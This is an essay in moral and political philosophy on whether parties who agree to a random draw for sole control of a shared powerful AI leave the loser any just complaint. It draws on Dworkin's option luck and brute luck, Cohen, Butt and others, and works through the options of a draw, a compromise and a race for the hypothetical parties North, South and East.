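# Consent to a lottery over control of a shared AI: option luck and the loser's complaint

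## A lottery over control of a shared AI, and what its loser might complain of

A lottery over control of a shared AI is a random draw among parties who own or depend on the same powerful AI system and cannot agree on what it should do. The winner alone directs the system from then on. The parties might be two governments that paid for the system together, or religious communities that all rely on it. The moral question is what the loser can still complain of if all the parties agreed to the draw beforehand.

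Most of the relevant work is in moral, political and legal philosophy, which has long debated gamblers who lose, risks that people accept and bargains struck under pressure. The AI literature is small. Nobody seems to have proposed, in 2025 or 2026, that rival parties settle control of a powerful AI by lot, though writers on AI do discuss shares, bargains and bets. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers deals to divide future resources before anyone knows who will lead. In a forum discussion of that paper, titled *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one commenter would prefer that the United States and China build a single "consensus" superintelligence together.

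Lotteries come up in AI governance mostly as a way to choose people who will deliberate. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends sortition, the selection of ordinary citizens by lottery. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) would give a representative citizens' assembly a say over how fast the technology advances. A member of such an assembly shares the decision with many others, whereas the winner of a lottery over a shared AI controls the whole system. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) is a little closer to this case. It belongs to a line of work on questioning the parties to find a lottery over outcomes that all of them would accept.

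The procedure most similar to the draw is one that economists call random dictatorship. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analysed it as a way to combine many people's preferences in a single AI model. It picks one person at random, with chances that the designer fixes in advance, and deploys the model that person likes best. Nobody gains by lying, because people's stated preferences matter only if they win, and a winner does best by having told the truth. The procedure can work badly when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. The draw will probably pick someone from the majority, and the group then suffers badly to satisfy a slight preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that random dictatorship can, at worst, deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the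 best possible total welfare. They examined four sets of real preferences, on subjects from kidney allocation to chatbot answers, and did not generally find intense minorities opposed by mild majorities, so the loss stayed limited. They do not recommend the procedure for deciding who controls a powerful AI.

### Why anyone would accept a draw

In many disputes, a compromise would serve everyone better. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagined two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One movement wants to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and the other wants to reduce the suffering of the animals in them. Each has an even chance of winning, and a win is worth 100 and a loss 0, so the race is worth 50 to each on average. If each side gave up what it cares about least, a compromise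 could keep the species that the first movement loves most and remove much of the suffering elsewhere. Tomasik put the value of this compromise at a guaranteed 60 or so for each side, which is more than either can expect from the race.

Some aims are poorly served by splitting control. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of two people who agree that worship matters above all but disagree about which deity to worship. No hybrid form of worship would satisfy both, so they have little to trade. Splitting control can even destroy value. Tomasik describes an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If all the available matter is worth 100 to this agent, half of it is worth only 25, so the agent prefers an even chance of getting everything, which is worth 50.

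Tomasik thought that agents of this kind are rare. Most people seem to have the opposite attitude to power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) observed in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives, although the average number of lives is the same.

A result from Wojtowicz and colleagues also narrows the case for a draw. In their mathematical setting, a single fixed model can match what random dictatorship gives each person on average, exactly or as closely as one likes. It does this by settling some requests one person's way and some another's. Parties in that setting would have no reason to stake everything on one draw. But the result assumes that the value of the AI's behaviour adds up request by request. A community that wants a whole society devoted to its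 god may get very little from an AI that serves that god on alternate requests. A draw makes most sense for parties with all-or-nothing aims like this.

Parties may also fail to reach a compromise that would suit them both. They may disagree about which side would win a fight, and therefore about what split is fair. One side may also threaten to make the world worse by the other's standards unless it gets concessions, a danger Forethought considers serious enough to undo much of the benefit of bargaining. A lottery needs less agreement than a joint policy, since the parties only have to agree on the odds and the prize.

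If the parties reach no agreement, each may try to build a rival system first. Bostrom and colleagues describe how such a race can lead developers to invest less in safety research and become less willing to accept delays while they install and test methods of control. Even the winner may end up with a worse AI than the one the parties could have shared.

### North, South and East

Suppose that two parties, North and South, share one powerful AI and have three options.

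| Option | What each party gets | Average for each party |
|---|---|---|
| The draw | 100 or 0, at even odds | 50 |
| A compromise policy | 40 for certain | 40 |
| No agreement, then a race | 60 or 0, at even odds | 30 |

Each average is an expected value, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. For the draw that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and for the race it is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. Winning the race is worth only 60 because of the haste and waste it involves.

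The numbers are utilities, so they already include each party's attitude to risk. The compromise is worth 40 to South because South would be equally content with a gamble that offered a 40 percent chance of sole control and a 60 percent chance of losing everything. The draw offers a 50 percent chance of sole control, so South prefers it. A critic who thinks South too bold has to dispute the figure of 40, because it already reflects South's caution. The numbers are not comparable between parties, so 40 for North need not be the same amount of benefit as 40 for South.

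The 0 stands for a total loss, in which the AI gives the loser's aims no weight and the loser has no later chance to change that. Few ordinary losses are this final. A party that loses an election can stand again, and a gambler who loses a month's wages can usually earn another month's. The loser of the draw gets 0, the same as the loser of the race, but would have got 40 under the compromise.

East is a third party that the AI's conduct will also affect, but North and South never asked East about the draw, and East has no chance of winning it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case, a girl from an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk when others create a superintelligent machine. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a matching share of the benefits if things go well. A common defence of voluntary deals, as Forethought states it, is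 that every party improves its prospects by its own judgement and nobody else is hurt. That defence has limits here, because North and South can vouch for their own prospects but cannot vouch for East that it won't be hurt.

### Before and after the draw

One can judge a gamble ex ante (before the draw, by each party's chances) or ex post (after the draw, by what each party got). Ex ante, North and South are equal, with an expected 50 each. Ex post, one has 100 and the other has 0, even if nobody cheated.

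A lottery with even odds can still change the parties' prospects. Bostrom and colleagues contrast a conventional lottery, in which people who hold more tickets can expect to win more, with an urn from which each person draws somebody else's whole position in life. Every name in the urn has the same chance of being drawn, yet the poor can expect to gain at the expense of the rich. North and South would have had equal chances in the race, so an even draw shifts no advantage from one to the other.

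A person can also have two kinds of second thoughts about a deal. They may regret it ex post simply because it went badly, which both sides knew would happen to one of them. Or they may come to see that the decision was a poor one ex ante, however things turned out. Forethought is mainly concerned with the second kind, and with how a court or an AI arbiter could tell it from the first. South can lose the draw without having made a poor decision, since 50 was better than 40 when South chose.

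A complaint here means a justified grievance that one person can press against another, so regret alone is not a complaint. A farmer whose crop dies in a drought may regret planting it without having a complaint against anyone. If the crop died because a neighbour diverted the stream, the farmer has a complaint against the neighbour. South's disappointment after the draw, however deep, does not by itself show that North has wronged South.

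Agreement can remove a complaint by acting as a waiver, which gives up a claim a person would otherwise have. A landlord who tells a tenant to forget about the rent for March cannot demand it in May, though the rent for April is still due. Because a waiver can cover some claims and not others, one has to know which claims South gave up by accepting the draw.

### Four complaints

Suppose that North wins. South could then press four complaints, and South's agreement bears on each of them differently.

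South might object that the draw took place at all: "We should never have tossed a coin for this when a policy worth 40 to each of us was available." The agreement counts most heavily against South here, because South knew about the compromise and chose the draw anyway. Unless something was wrong with that choice, it is hard to see how North wronged South by going along with it.

South might instead object that the result still stands: "The coin fell a year ago, and you still refuse to share control with me." South can say this while admitting that the draw was a reasonable bet, because the complaint is about the gap between 100 and 0 that the draw produced and North's refusal to narrow it. The terms gave the winner control from then on, so South seems to have agreed to this too. But someone who thinks so large a gap is unjust may doubt that consenting once rules out any complaint about it.

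A third protest concerns how North uses its control: "I agreed that you would run the AI, and you are using it to shut down my hospitals." Agreeing on who decides is different from agreeing to every decision. A worker who accepts a manager's authority over the day's tasks has not agreed to rob a bank. South accepted that the AI might ignore its aims, but arguably not that the AI might attack its hospitals. Careful parties would write down the limits in advance. Forethought suggests similar limits for early deals over resources, such as restrictions on using them to build weapons.

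South might also complain that North refuses to help: "My people are hungry, you could feed them at almost no cost, and you will not." This complaint hardly depends on the draw, since a hungry neighbour who had never gambled with North could make it too. The low cost also matters. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its national income would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life, and they argue that in such a case it matters most that the state gives something rather than nothing. Sole control of a powerful AI could put North in that position. South would have given up this complaint only if the agreement included something like a promise never to ask for help, and merely accepting the draw includes no such promise.

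East can make all four protests, and it has made no agreement that counts against them. Its version of the first is harsher: "You gambled with my future and did not ask me."

### The simple argument from agreement

Against all of South's protests, North has a short reply:

1. The loser freely agreed to a fair procedure.
2. Whoever freely agrees to a fair procedure accepts its result.
3. So the loser has no complaint.

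The reply is strong. If two friends toss a coin for the last concert ticket and the loser demands it anyway, the loser is treating the winner badly. Both ran the same risk, and if the coin had fallen the other way, the loser would have kept the ticket and expected the friend to accept it. North can say the same to South, who would now be directing the AI if the draw had gone differently. The argument also has support in political philosophy from Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which is how deliberate gambles turn out, and brute luck, which is how risks people did not choose turn out.

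Each step of the argument can still fail. If South agreed under a threat from North, or because the race was too dreadful to face, it may not have agreed freely. The parties may have agreed only because they held different beliefs about what the agreement involved, and East never agreed at all. The second premise assumes that accepting a fair procedure settles what the loser must put up with, but philosophers dispute whether a fair gamble makes its result just. South has also staked everything it wants from the AI, whereas the friends tossed for one ticket.

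The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. Someone who accepts the result of the draw accepts that North now directs the AI. It does not follow from that alone that North may direct it against South's hospitals or leave South's people hungry.

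## Option luck and brute luck

The legal and political philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck in a 1981 article on what it would mean for people to have equal resources. Option luck, he wrote, is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out". People have it when they gain or lose by taking on "an isolated risk" that they "should have anticipated and might have declined". Brute luck is "how risks fall out that are not in that sense deliberate gambles". In the standard examples, which Knight's *Luck Egalitarianism* (2013) takes from Dworkin, someone whose shares rise has good option luck, and someone hit by an unexpected meteorite has bad brute luck.

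Dworkin held that bad brute luck calls for redistribution and that bad option luck does not, provided that people started out equal. Many egalitarians adopted this idea, and their view, now called luck egalitarianism, holds that inequalities due to luck are unjust, usually with an exception for option luck. So South can ask North for a share in the name of equality if its loss in the draw is brute luck, but not if it is option luck.

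### The conditions for option luck

Option luck requires a deliberate gamble, as when someone buys shares but not when a meteorite hits them. The draw clearly meets this condition, since North and South knew they were entering a lottery and knew the odds. But some deliberate risks don't seem like gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives the case of a person who has a duty to save someone from a burning house and gets burned in the process. By Dworkin's definition the burns are bad option luck, yet it seems unjust for the rescuer to bear the whole cost of treating them. South would resemble the rescuer if it had accepted the draw mainly to spare East the dangers of a race.

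The risk must also be isolated, which on a natural reading means that a person can distinguish it from the rest of life and accept or decline it separately. The buyer of shares chooses the company and the sum, and can keep the rest of the money in a bank. The risk of a meteorite, however, comes with living anywhere on Earth. The draw has a date and known odds, so South can distinguish it from other risks, but South cannot choose how much to stake, and a loss would affect everything that South hoped to get from the AI. The draw is therefore isolated as an event, but its effects are far from isolated, and Dworkin's two examples don't show which kind of isolation matters.

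Option luck requires that the person should have anticipated the risk. A careless buyer who never considered that shares can fall still has option luck, whereas nobody had reason to expect the meteorite. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, shows why foresight matters with an example in which Smith and Jones face the same two options. One yields 100 and the other yields 0, but both people reasonably believe that each option yields 60. Smith happens to pick the good one and Jones the bad one. Vallentyne finds it strange to hold Jones to a result that Jones could not have foreseen, and equally strange to entitle Smith to the windfall. Smith got 40 more than expected and Jones got 60 less. If they share both surprises equally, Smith gives up 20 of the gain and covers 30 of the shortfall, and each ends with 50.

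South foresaw an even chance of getting 0. But suppose nobody could have foreseen how capable the AI would become, and sole control turns out to be worth 300 to North instead of 100. The extra 200 was not part of the gamble the parties took. By Vallentyne's reasoning, it is brute luck, and an egalitarian could ask North to share it.

Foreseeing a harm does not always make it fair. In a prisoners' dilemma, two people do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by exploiting the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who cooperates, knowing that the other person may defect, and loses. That loss results from a calculated gamble, but it still seems unjust. South may likewise have known that North might turn the AI against South's hospitals, and trusted North not to. Taking this risk knowingly would not make the attack just.

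Finally, option luck requires that the person could have declined the risk. Vallentyne describes two travellers in a storm who can stop or keep going, and who know that their chance of being hit by lightning is the same either way. Both stop, and lightning hits one of them. They foresaw the danger and made an informed choice, but they could do nothing to change the risk, so the injury is brute luck. Whether someone could have declined a risk depends on the choices they had over their whole life. A borrower whose legs a loan shark is about to break cannot escape now, but could have avoided the danger by not borrowing.

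South could decline the draw as long as the compromise was on offer, but the compromise also needed North's consent. If North would have refused it, South's only alternative was the race, with the same even chance of ending with 0. One might reply that South should have foreseen the dispute and insisted on a rule for settling disputes before it helped to pay for a shared AI. Whether that reply is fair depends on how foreseeable the dispute was and whether North would have agreed to such a rule.

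East could not decline. It may have known about the draw and fully understood the odds, but it had no say in whether the draw took place. The result is brute luck for East, as a meteorite strike would be, except that two other parties brought it about.

Dworkin's defence of option luck also assumes that people start with equal resources. He imagined immigrants on a desert island who bid in an auction for everything on it, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. Their shares are equal if they pass what he called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefers anybody else's bundle once the auction ends. Lecture notes from Pomona College apply the test to gambling. Two people with equal shares play the same casino game, and one wins while the other loses. The loser would now rather have the winner's chips, but they still pass the test because they started with the same resources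 and took the same gamble.

North and South took the same gamble too, but they may not have started with equal resources. If North was already rich enough to do well without the AI and South was not, South would have preferred North's position before the coin toss, and Dworkin's defence would not apply as it stands.

### Why let the result stand?

Dworkin's argument for leaving winners and losers as they are can be set out in steps:

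1. Among people with equal resources, some want a life that includes gambles and others want a safer one.
2. People should bear the cost of the life they choose, and that cost is whatever others go without to make it possible.
3. A safer life costs the chance of large gains, and a life with gambles costs the risk of losing.
4. So gamblers who lose have paid a fair price for their chance of winning, and people who played safe have no claim on the winners.
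5. If winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and neither winners nor losers could have the life they wanted.
6. So justice should let the results of gambles stand.

The idea of a price works best when comparing people who gambled with people who did not. If North had entered a lottery and South had stayed at home, South could hardly ask for part of the prize, because it had kept its own stake safe. But North and South both entered, on the same terms and at the same price. Knight (2012), in *Distributive Luck*, asks why egalitarians should want to protect people's power to create inequalities between themselves and others who made similar choices. So North has to rely mainly on step 5 against South.

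Step 5 is true of some risks and false of others. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, considers taxing everyone who takes up a risky activity and giving the proceeds to the unlucky. Such a tax on smokers or mountaineers would not be absurd, and presumably people would still climb mountains. A similar tax on small bets would amount to a ban, because people bet for the chance to come out ahead. The draw is more like a bet. Both parties entered it to win sole control, and if the winner had to share control equally, there would be no prize. They would be back with something like the compromise, which both liked less.

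So step 5 gives North a good reason to keep sole control, but little reason to refuse all help. If both parties had known that the winner would have to feed the loser's hungry people at almost no cost, both would still have agreed to the draw. Fleurbaey describes a motorcyclist who briefly takes off his helmet to feel the wind, crashes, and will die without a very expensive operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fleurbaey thinks that justice requires others to help, whereas people drawn to Dworkin's position would call the help charity. South's fourth complaint, that North refuses to help, depends partly on which view is right.

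Fleurbaey's main criticism is that nobody is ever responsible for being lucky or unlucky. He considers two accounts of responsibility that egalitarians have defended. On one account, people are responsible for what they control. Gamblers control whether they gamble, but unless they cheat they do not control whether they win. On the other, which Dworkin prefers, people are responsible for their ambitions and tastes. Gamblers may have a taste for risk, but hardly anyone has a taste for losing. Fleurbaey accepts that a risky life includes the chance of bad luck, and that governments may therefore have to allow some gambles. But he considers this a conclusion about policy, which does not make losers responsible for having lost.

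Fleurbaey therefore judges gambles ex post, and he argues that this can be done even before the result is known. An observer who already knew how the coin would land would think the losing party was making a mistake by gambling, unless that party enjoyed the risk so much that it would have no regrets. An ordinary observer does not know which party will lose, but in a case like the draw, everyone knows that one party will end with 100 and the other with 0. If only this pattern matters for justice, and not which party wins, an ordinary observer can judge the draw in advance as well as the all-knowing one.

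This is a strong objection to the argument that South's responsibility for the result makes it just. South did not make the coin fall against it. North can accept that and still defend its position, because South agreed to let the coin decide. A person who promises to pay if it rains tomorrow must pay if it rains, though nobody is responsible for the weather. This defence rests on the agreement, so it would hold even if Dworkin's account of luck were wrong.

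### Insuring against the draw

A loss caused by bad brute luck can count as option luck if the person could have insured against it. Dworkin regarded buying or rejecting insurance as a calculated gamble. Going blind from a genetic condition is brute luck, because nobody could have declined the risk. But if the person turned down a suitable policy, being worse off than others as a result reflects option luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this holds only if suitable insurance was available. If no amount of money could make up for blindness, or if the policy was unreasonably expensive, the disadvantage is still at least partly brute luck.

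It is not obvious what could insure South against losing the draw. A payout from an outside company seems a poor replacement for a say over an AI that may determine what money can buy, and North might be able to use that AI to stop the company from paying.

North and South could instead insure each other by agreeing beforehand that the winner will have the AI do some work for the loser. Suppose this raised the loser from 0 to 20 and lowered the winner from 100 to 85. Each party's average would then be 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 20 = 52.5, compared with 50 from the draw alone. If South turned down that offer and then lost, it would be hard to deny that its fall to 0 was option luck. If the parties had all-or-nothing aims, the winner might have to give up too much for such insurance to be worthwhile. If raising the loser to 20 lowered the winner to 60, for example, the average would be only 40, and both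 would do better without insurance.

The compromise gives each party 40 for certain, so it already works as full insurance, under which a party would get the same however the coin fell. A party that chooses the draw instead is in effect turning down that insurance because the premium, 10 of the 50 it can expect from the draw, is too high. By Dworkin's reasoning, this makes the loser's position a matter of option luck, as long as the compromise was really available.

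Any promise of help must also be enforceable after the draw. Once North alone directs the AI, South may have no way to make North keep the promise, so the parties might need to build the obligation into the system before they toss the coin. If they cannot do that, South cannot rely on the insurance.

Dworkin proposed hypothetical insurance for people who never had a chance to insure, such as those born with a disability. Under his proposal, society should compensate them at the level of cover that people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk. For East, this would mean estimating how much cover it would have bought against the draw and having North and South provide it. The Pomona notes raise the objection that someone who only hypothetically bought insurance has not exercised any option. Hypothetical insurance may still be a sensible way to decide how much to pay a party that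 never took the gamble, even if it cannot turn that party's brute luck into option luck.

### When every option is risky

Dworkin acknowledged that option luck and brute luck may differ only in degree. Vallentyne thinks this is a fundamental problem for anyone who wants to compensate for brute luck alone. Suppose a person must choose between a 50 percent chance of 100 and a 50.00001 percent chance of 100, with 0 as the other result in both cases. The person has some influence over the outcome, but it would be odd if so small an influence made the whole result option luck. One would have to divide the result between the two kinds of luck according to the person's influence, and Vallentyne doubts there is a plausible way to do this.

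The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a less artificial case. A farmer can choose a 75 percent risk of losing the crop to cold weather or a 70 percent risk of losing it to flooding. Either risk is avoidable on its own, but the farmer is likely to lose the crop either way, so the loss is mostly brute luck. South is even more constrained if the compromise is unavailable. Its chance of ending with 0 is one half in both the draw and the race, so its choice affects how much it would win but not its chance of losing everything.

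Sandbu (2004) proposed a way to distinguish option luck from brute luck when every choice carries some risk. On this "least risky prospect" view, brute luck is the luck already present in the least risky option that it would be reasonable to choose. If a person takes a bigger risk than that, the added luck is option luck.

Suppose first that the compromise is on offer and is a reasonable choice. It involves no risk, so South can avoid luck entirely. Everything the draw adds is option luck, including the whole gap between North's 100 and South's 0. Sandbu's view and Dworkin's definition agree in this case.

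Now suppose the draw and the race are the only options. If one measures risk by the gap between the possible results, the race is less risky, because its results are 60 apart and the draw's are 100 apart. The luck in the race, an even chance of 60 or 0, is then brute luck. Choosing the draw over the race makes a win worth 40 more and a loss no worse. So South's loss is entirely brute luck, and at most the last 40 of North's 100 is option luck.

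However, the race is probably not a reasonable choice, because it has the same chance of 0 as the draw and a smaller prize. If no sensible party would choose it, the draw is the only reasonable option and therefore the least risky reasonable option, so the whole gap between 100 and 0 becomes brute luck. Whether or not the race counts as reasonable, South now has a claim to redistribution that it did not have when the compromise was available, although the coin, the odds and the wording of the agreement are the same.

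The verdict therefore depends on what counts as reasonable, and Sandbu admits that this must come from another theory, which may not favour equality. A religious community might say that no one could reasonably expect it to accept a compromise in which the AI serves a rival god half the time. If this is right, the compromise does not count as a reasonable alternative, and the community's loss in the draw is brute luck. The parties with the best reason to hold a draw, those with all-or-nothing aims, would then also have the best claim to compensation after losing it. Dworkin would probably resist this conclusion, because he holds people responsible for their own convictions and ambitions. On his view, a community that finds every compromise intolerable would have to bear the consequences of that conviction itself.

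Vallentyne raises another worry about reasonableness with the case of someone who can either get an education and live a wonderful life or become a drug addict and live a terrible one. Only the education is reasonable, so the wonderful life was not reasonably avoidable, and the test would class it as brute luck even though the person freely chose it. Similarly, when the draw is the only reasonable option, North's win counts as brute luck even though North chose the draw freely and would choose it again.

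Other philosophers have looked for a test that depends less on which alternatives are available. Hyams (2017), in *When do Risky Choices Justify Inequality?*, discusses a proposal by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen that compares the gambles people took. Under this proposal, with some qualifications, an inequality between two gamblers is justified if their gambles "involved identical outcomes with identical probabilities", or if both regarded the gambles as equally good. North and South seem to meet this condition, since they had the same odds of winning the same control. East does not, because it had no chance of winning.

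Hyams objects that two people can face identical risks even though one loves the risk and the other would have taken something safer if offered it. Hyams therefore asks whether the person would have swapped the gamble for a safe option with the same expected outcome. Someone forced to gamble in a casino who would have gone there anyway has no claim to compensation for losing. Someone who would gladly have taken the safe option does have a claim, even if they agreed to gamble.

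Applying this test to the draw requires choosing the right measure. In the running example, the numbers already include each party's attitude to risk, so South is as content with a certain 50 as with the draw, and the test is inconclusive. It works better if one measures the outcome by how much control each party gets. The safe equivalent of an even chance of sole control is then half the control for certain. A party with all-or-nothing aims would turn that down, so by Hyams's test it has no claim on the winner, even if nobody offered it half. A more cautious party that entered the draw only because it could not get a half share would have a claim. This result is nearly the opposite of what the religious community hoped to get from Sandbu's view.

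Vallentyne would not use the distinction to decide what justice requires. He holds that people should start life with equally valuable opportunities, and that a society may then either leave later luck alone or share out its effects. It must share them if doing so makes everyone's initial opportunities more valuable, but it has to announce the scheme before people act. Extended to North and South, this view would favour the mutual insurance that raises each party's average from 50 to 52.5, if they arrange it before the draw. If they did not, North's refusal to share afterwards need not be unjust.

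However, equal opportunities at the start may not be enough for justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a caste society that assigns babies to castes by a fair lottery. The babies all start with the same prospects, yet the society still seems unjust. Unlike the babies, North and South agreed to their draw, but the loser has no later chance to change the result. In that respect, losing the draw is more like being born into a low caste than like losing at a casino.

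## Whether a fair gamble leaves a just result

G. A. Cohen was a luck egalitarian, but he came to doubt the usual luck egalitarian view that inequalities due to option luck are just. In *Fairness and Legitimacy in Justice, And: Does Option Luck Ever Preserve Justice?*, Cohen (2011) asked whether a gamble between equals leaves a just result. He answered that the result is unfair, though nobody may complain about it. The essay was his last published statement on luck egalitarianism, and he left parts of the question open, saying he would still be working on it if the book had not had a deadline.

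### The coin toss and the gift

Cohen imagined two people, A and B, who are alike in every respect that bears on distributive justice. They have the same circumstances and tastes, including a taste for gambling. Each has $100,000 and stakes half of it on the toss of a coin. The winner ends with $150,000 and the loser with $50,000.

Cohen called this result legitimate, meaning roughly that nobody has a just grievance against it. At a minimum, the loser cannot complain if nobody makes the winner give the money back. But Cohen also called the result unfair. The original shares were fair because they were equal, and by that standard the new, unequal shares are unfair. Nothing about the winner justifies having three times as much as the loser.

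Dworkin, who thought that people should be free to choose lives that include gambles, would call the result entirely just. Cohen replied with the case of a group whose members have equal shares and all agree that the others will give half of what they own to two members, Sarah and Jane. If there are ten people with $100 each, Sarah and Jane end with $300 each and the other eight with $50 each. Cohen thought this result unfair by the same standard that made the original shares fair, even though it would be wrong to undo the transfer against everyone's wishes. The eight cannot complain, because they agreed to the transfer, but their agreement does not make the result fair. He thought the same was true of an agreement to gamble.

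The gift is an easier case for Dworkin than the gamble, because the eight wanted Sarah and Jane to be richer and got what they wanted, whereas the losing gambler agreed to a procedure and hoped to win. If a unanimous vote for an inequality cannot make it fair, an agreement to risk one probably cannot either. But someone could think the gift leaves a fair result, because all ten have what they chose, and still doubt that the coin toss does.

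John Rawls used the term "pure procedural justice" for cases in which a fair procedure makes its result just, whatever the result is. But fair odds alone do not explain why the loser in Cohen's example has no complaint. If a bully had forced A and B to bet, the coin would be just as fair, and the loser could still demand the money back. The agreement to bet must be part of the explanation, as Cohen said.

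On Cohen's account, then, if North and South agreed freely, the result of their draw is legitimate between them. North may keep control, and South has no just grievance about that. But they had the same chances and took the same risk, so it is unfair that one has 100 and the other 0. East never agreed, so their agreement cannot make the result legitimate for East.

### Telling the loser "you could easily have won"

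Lotteries can also be fair without anyone's agreement, as when two patients have equal claims to a single kidney. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, asks what we can say to the patient who loses. Besides giving both patients the same chance beforehand, we should be able to tell the loser truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way.

A coin toss passes this test, because a slightly different flick of the thumb would have reversed it. Suppose instead that a hospital gives the kidney to the patient who was conceived on an even date, and nobody yet knows who that is. The loser could hardly have won, even though each patient seems to have an equal chance, because a child conceived on another day would almost certainly have had different genes. Spiekermann finds a similar fault in reusing the number from an old university lottery. With a different number, the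 loser would have studied in another city, made other friends and become quite a different person.

North can therefore give South a better reason if they toss a coin than if they look up a settled fact, such as whether South's founders signed its constitution on an even date. A South founded at another time might have had a different history and wanted different things from the AI.

But this reason only helps to explain why South should be the one to lose when somebody must. Philosophers usually recommend lotteries for scarce goods that cannot sensibly be divided. Half a kidney is useless, so the only way to treat the patients equally would be to let both go without. Money can be divided, and A and B had already divided it. North and South could also divide control under the compromise, at 40 each, so the winner cannot say that somebody had to end with nothing. If their aims were so all-or-nothing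 that the compromise was worth almost nothing to either, the draw would be more like the kidney case, and a lottery might be the fairest method available.

### Butt's reply

Cohen believed the gamble between A and B was the best possible case for option luck, so he argued that if it does not preserve justice, no gamble does. Butt (2012), in *Option luck, gambling, and fairness*, accepts the verdict on A and B for the sake of argument but rejects the generalisation. Cohen made the gamblers identical to keep brute luck out of the example, but this also removed anything that could have made the inequality between them fair.

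Butt distinguishes two principles of fairness:

- The origin principle: an inequality is fair only if it arises from some difference between people that matters morally.
- The proportion principle: an inequality is fair only to the extent that it matches such a difference.

If Afua works twice as hard as Belinda and earns twice as much, the inequality in their pay can satisfy both the origin principle and the proportion principle. Suppose instead that a farmer tries an untested fertiliser that her neighbours avoid. Whether her crop thrives or dies, she ends up unequal to them because she took a risk that they declined. This inequality can satisfy the origin principle, but it does not satisfy the proportion principle, because chance determines its size. Gambles could satisfy the proportion principle only if being lucky were itself a morally relevant difference, which Butt considers ridiculous.

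Butt says that two people belong to the same "luck cohort" if they have chosen to expose themselves to the same degree of risk. A gambler and someone who abstains are therefore in different cohorts, as are two gamblers who take unequal risks. This difference can be relevant, so inequalities between cohorts can be fair. A and B are in the same cohort. One called heads and the other tails, but that difference has no moral significance, since they could both have called tails and asked somebody else to pick the winner at random.

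This is a good reply to Cohen's claim that gambles never preserve justice. A coin toss between two identical people cannot show that choices about risk never matter to fairness. But the reply does not establish that any gamble leaves a fair result, because the origin principle gives only a necessary condition. An inequality could satisfy it and still be unfair for some other reason. Butt leaves open which differences matter morally.

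The origin principle also places no limit on the size of a fair inequality. Butt mentions a bet in which A wins if a die shows 1 or 2, at odds of two to one. A has a one-in-three chance of winning and B has a two-in-three chance, so they are in different luck cohorts, though neither can expect to gain on average. If they bet large sums this way and one ends up much richer, the origin principle would allow us to call this inequality fair while condemning a similar one that came from a coin toss. It is hard to believe that swapping a coin for a die matters so much.

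North and South could exploit this weakness. If North took a 51 percent chance of winning and compensated South slightly for its 49 percent chance, they would no longer be in the same cohort, although one of them would still end with almost everything. A defender of Butt could reply that such a small difference in risk does not matter morally. But if larger inequalities require larger differences in risk, Butt's principle starts to resemble the proportion principle, which gambles cannot satisfy.

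### A party that declined the draw

North and South took the same gamble, so they belong to the same luck cohort, and Butt's reply does not show that the result of their draw is fair. By the origin principle, the difference between North's 100 and South's 0 is as unfair as the difference between A and B.

But suppose the AI had a third owner, more cautious than the other two. This owner declined the draw and took a small guaranteed share, worth 10 to it, which left the prize almost unchanged. North and South then tossed the coin, and North won. The cautious owner belongs to a different cohort from both of them. It may envy North, but it chose safety while North risked ending with nothing. South may envy the cautious owner's 10, but South turned down that kind of safety. Butt's reply offers a defense of both inequalities.

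So fairness would favour moving something from North to South, but not from North to the cautious owner. These verdicts are hard to combine. If everyone had known in advance that the winner would share control equally, North and South would have run no real risk. They would then have had no better claim to a large share than the cautious owner, who settled for 10 because it believed the alternative was a gamble. Equalising shares within a cohort can thus remove the difference in risk that justified the inequality between cohorts.

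Butt's view works better if North's sharing is partial or if nobody could count on it beforehand. South would then have faced a real risk of ending with little or nothing, which the cautious owner would have avoided.

### Gambles that create something

Butt also distinguishes gambles that move resources between people from gambles that change the total. The coin toss between A and B is zero-sum, since one gains the $50,000 that the other loses and together they still have $200,000. But suppose one person invests in an expedition to recover a sunken ship's cargo before it spoils, and another declines to invest. If the expedition succeeds, the total grows, and the investor's gain does not come from anyone else.

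Butt thinks a gambler's gains are easiest to call fair in a case like this one, where only some people take a risk that could benefit everyone. Someone who buys twenty times as many lottery tickets as somebody else has also taken a different risk, but only in the hope of winning other people's money. One could hold that any difference in risk matters morally, in which case both the investor and the lottery player could fairly keep their gains. Or one could hold that it matters only when the practice tends to do some good, which would favour only the investor.

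The draw seems to do some good, since it yields a total utility of 100, compared with 80 for the compromise. Adding the two parties' utilities is only illustrative, but each party also does better on average by entering. A and B can expect no such gain in money, because each stakes $50,000 and gets back 0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $50,000 on average.

In Butt's most similar example, two farmers try the same experimental fertiliser, one on carrots and the other on potatoes. The carrot crop doubles and the potato crop dies. Like North and South, the farmers are in the same luck cohort, and their gamble is not zero-sum. Butt thinks the most obvious response is that the result is unfair, because choosing carrots was like calling heads. He expects many people to be unconvinced by the reply that the choice of carrots matters morally because it increased the harvest.

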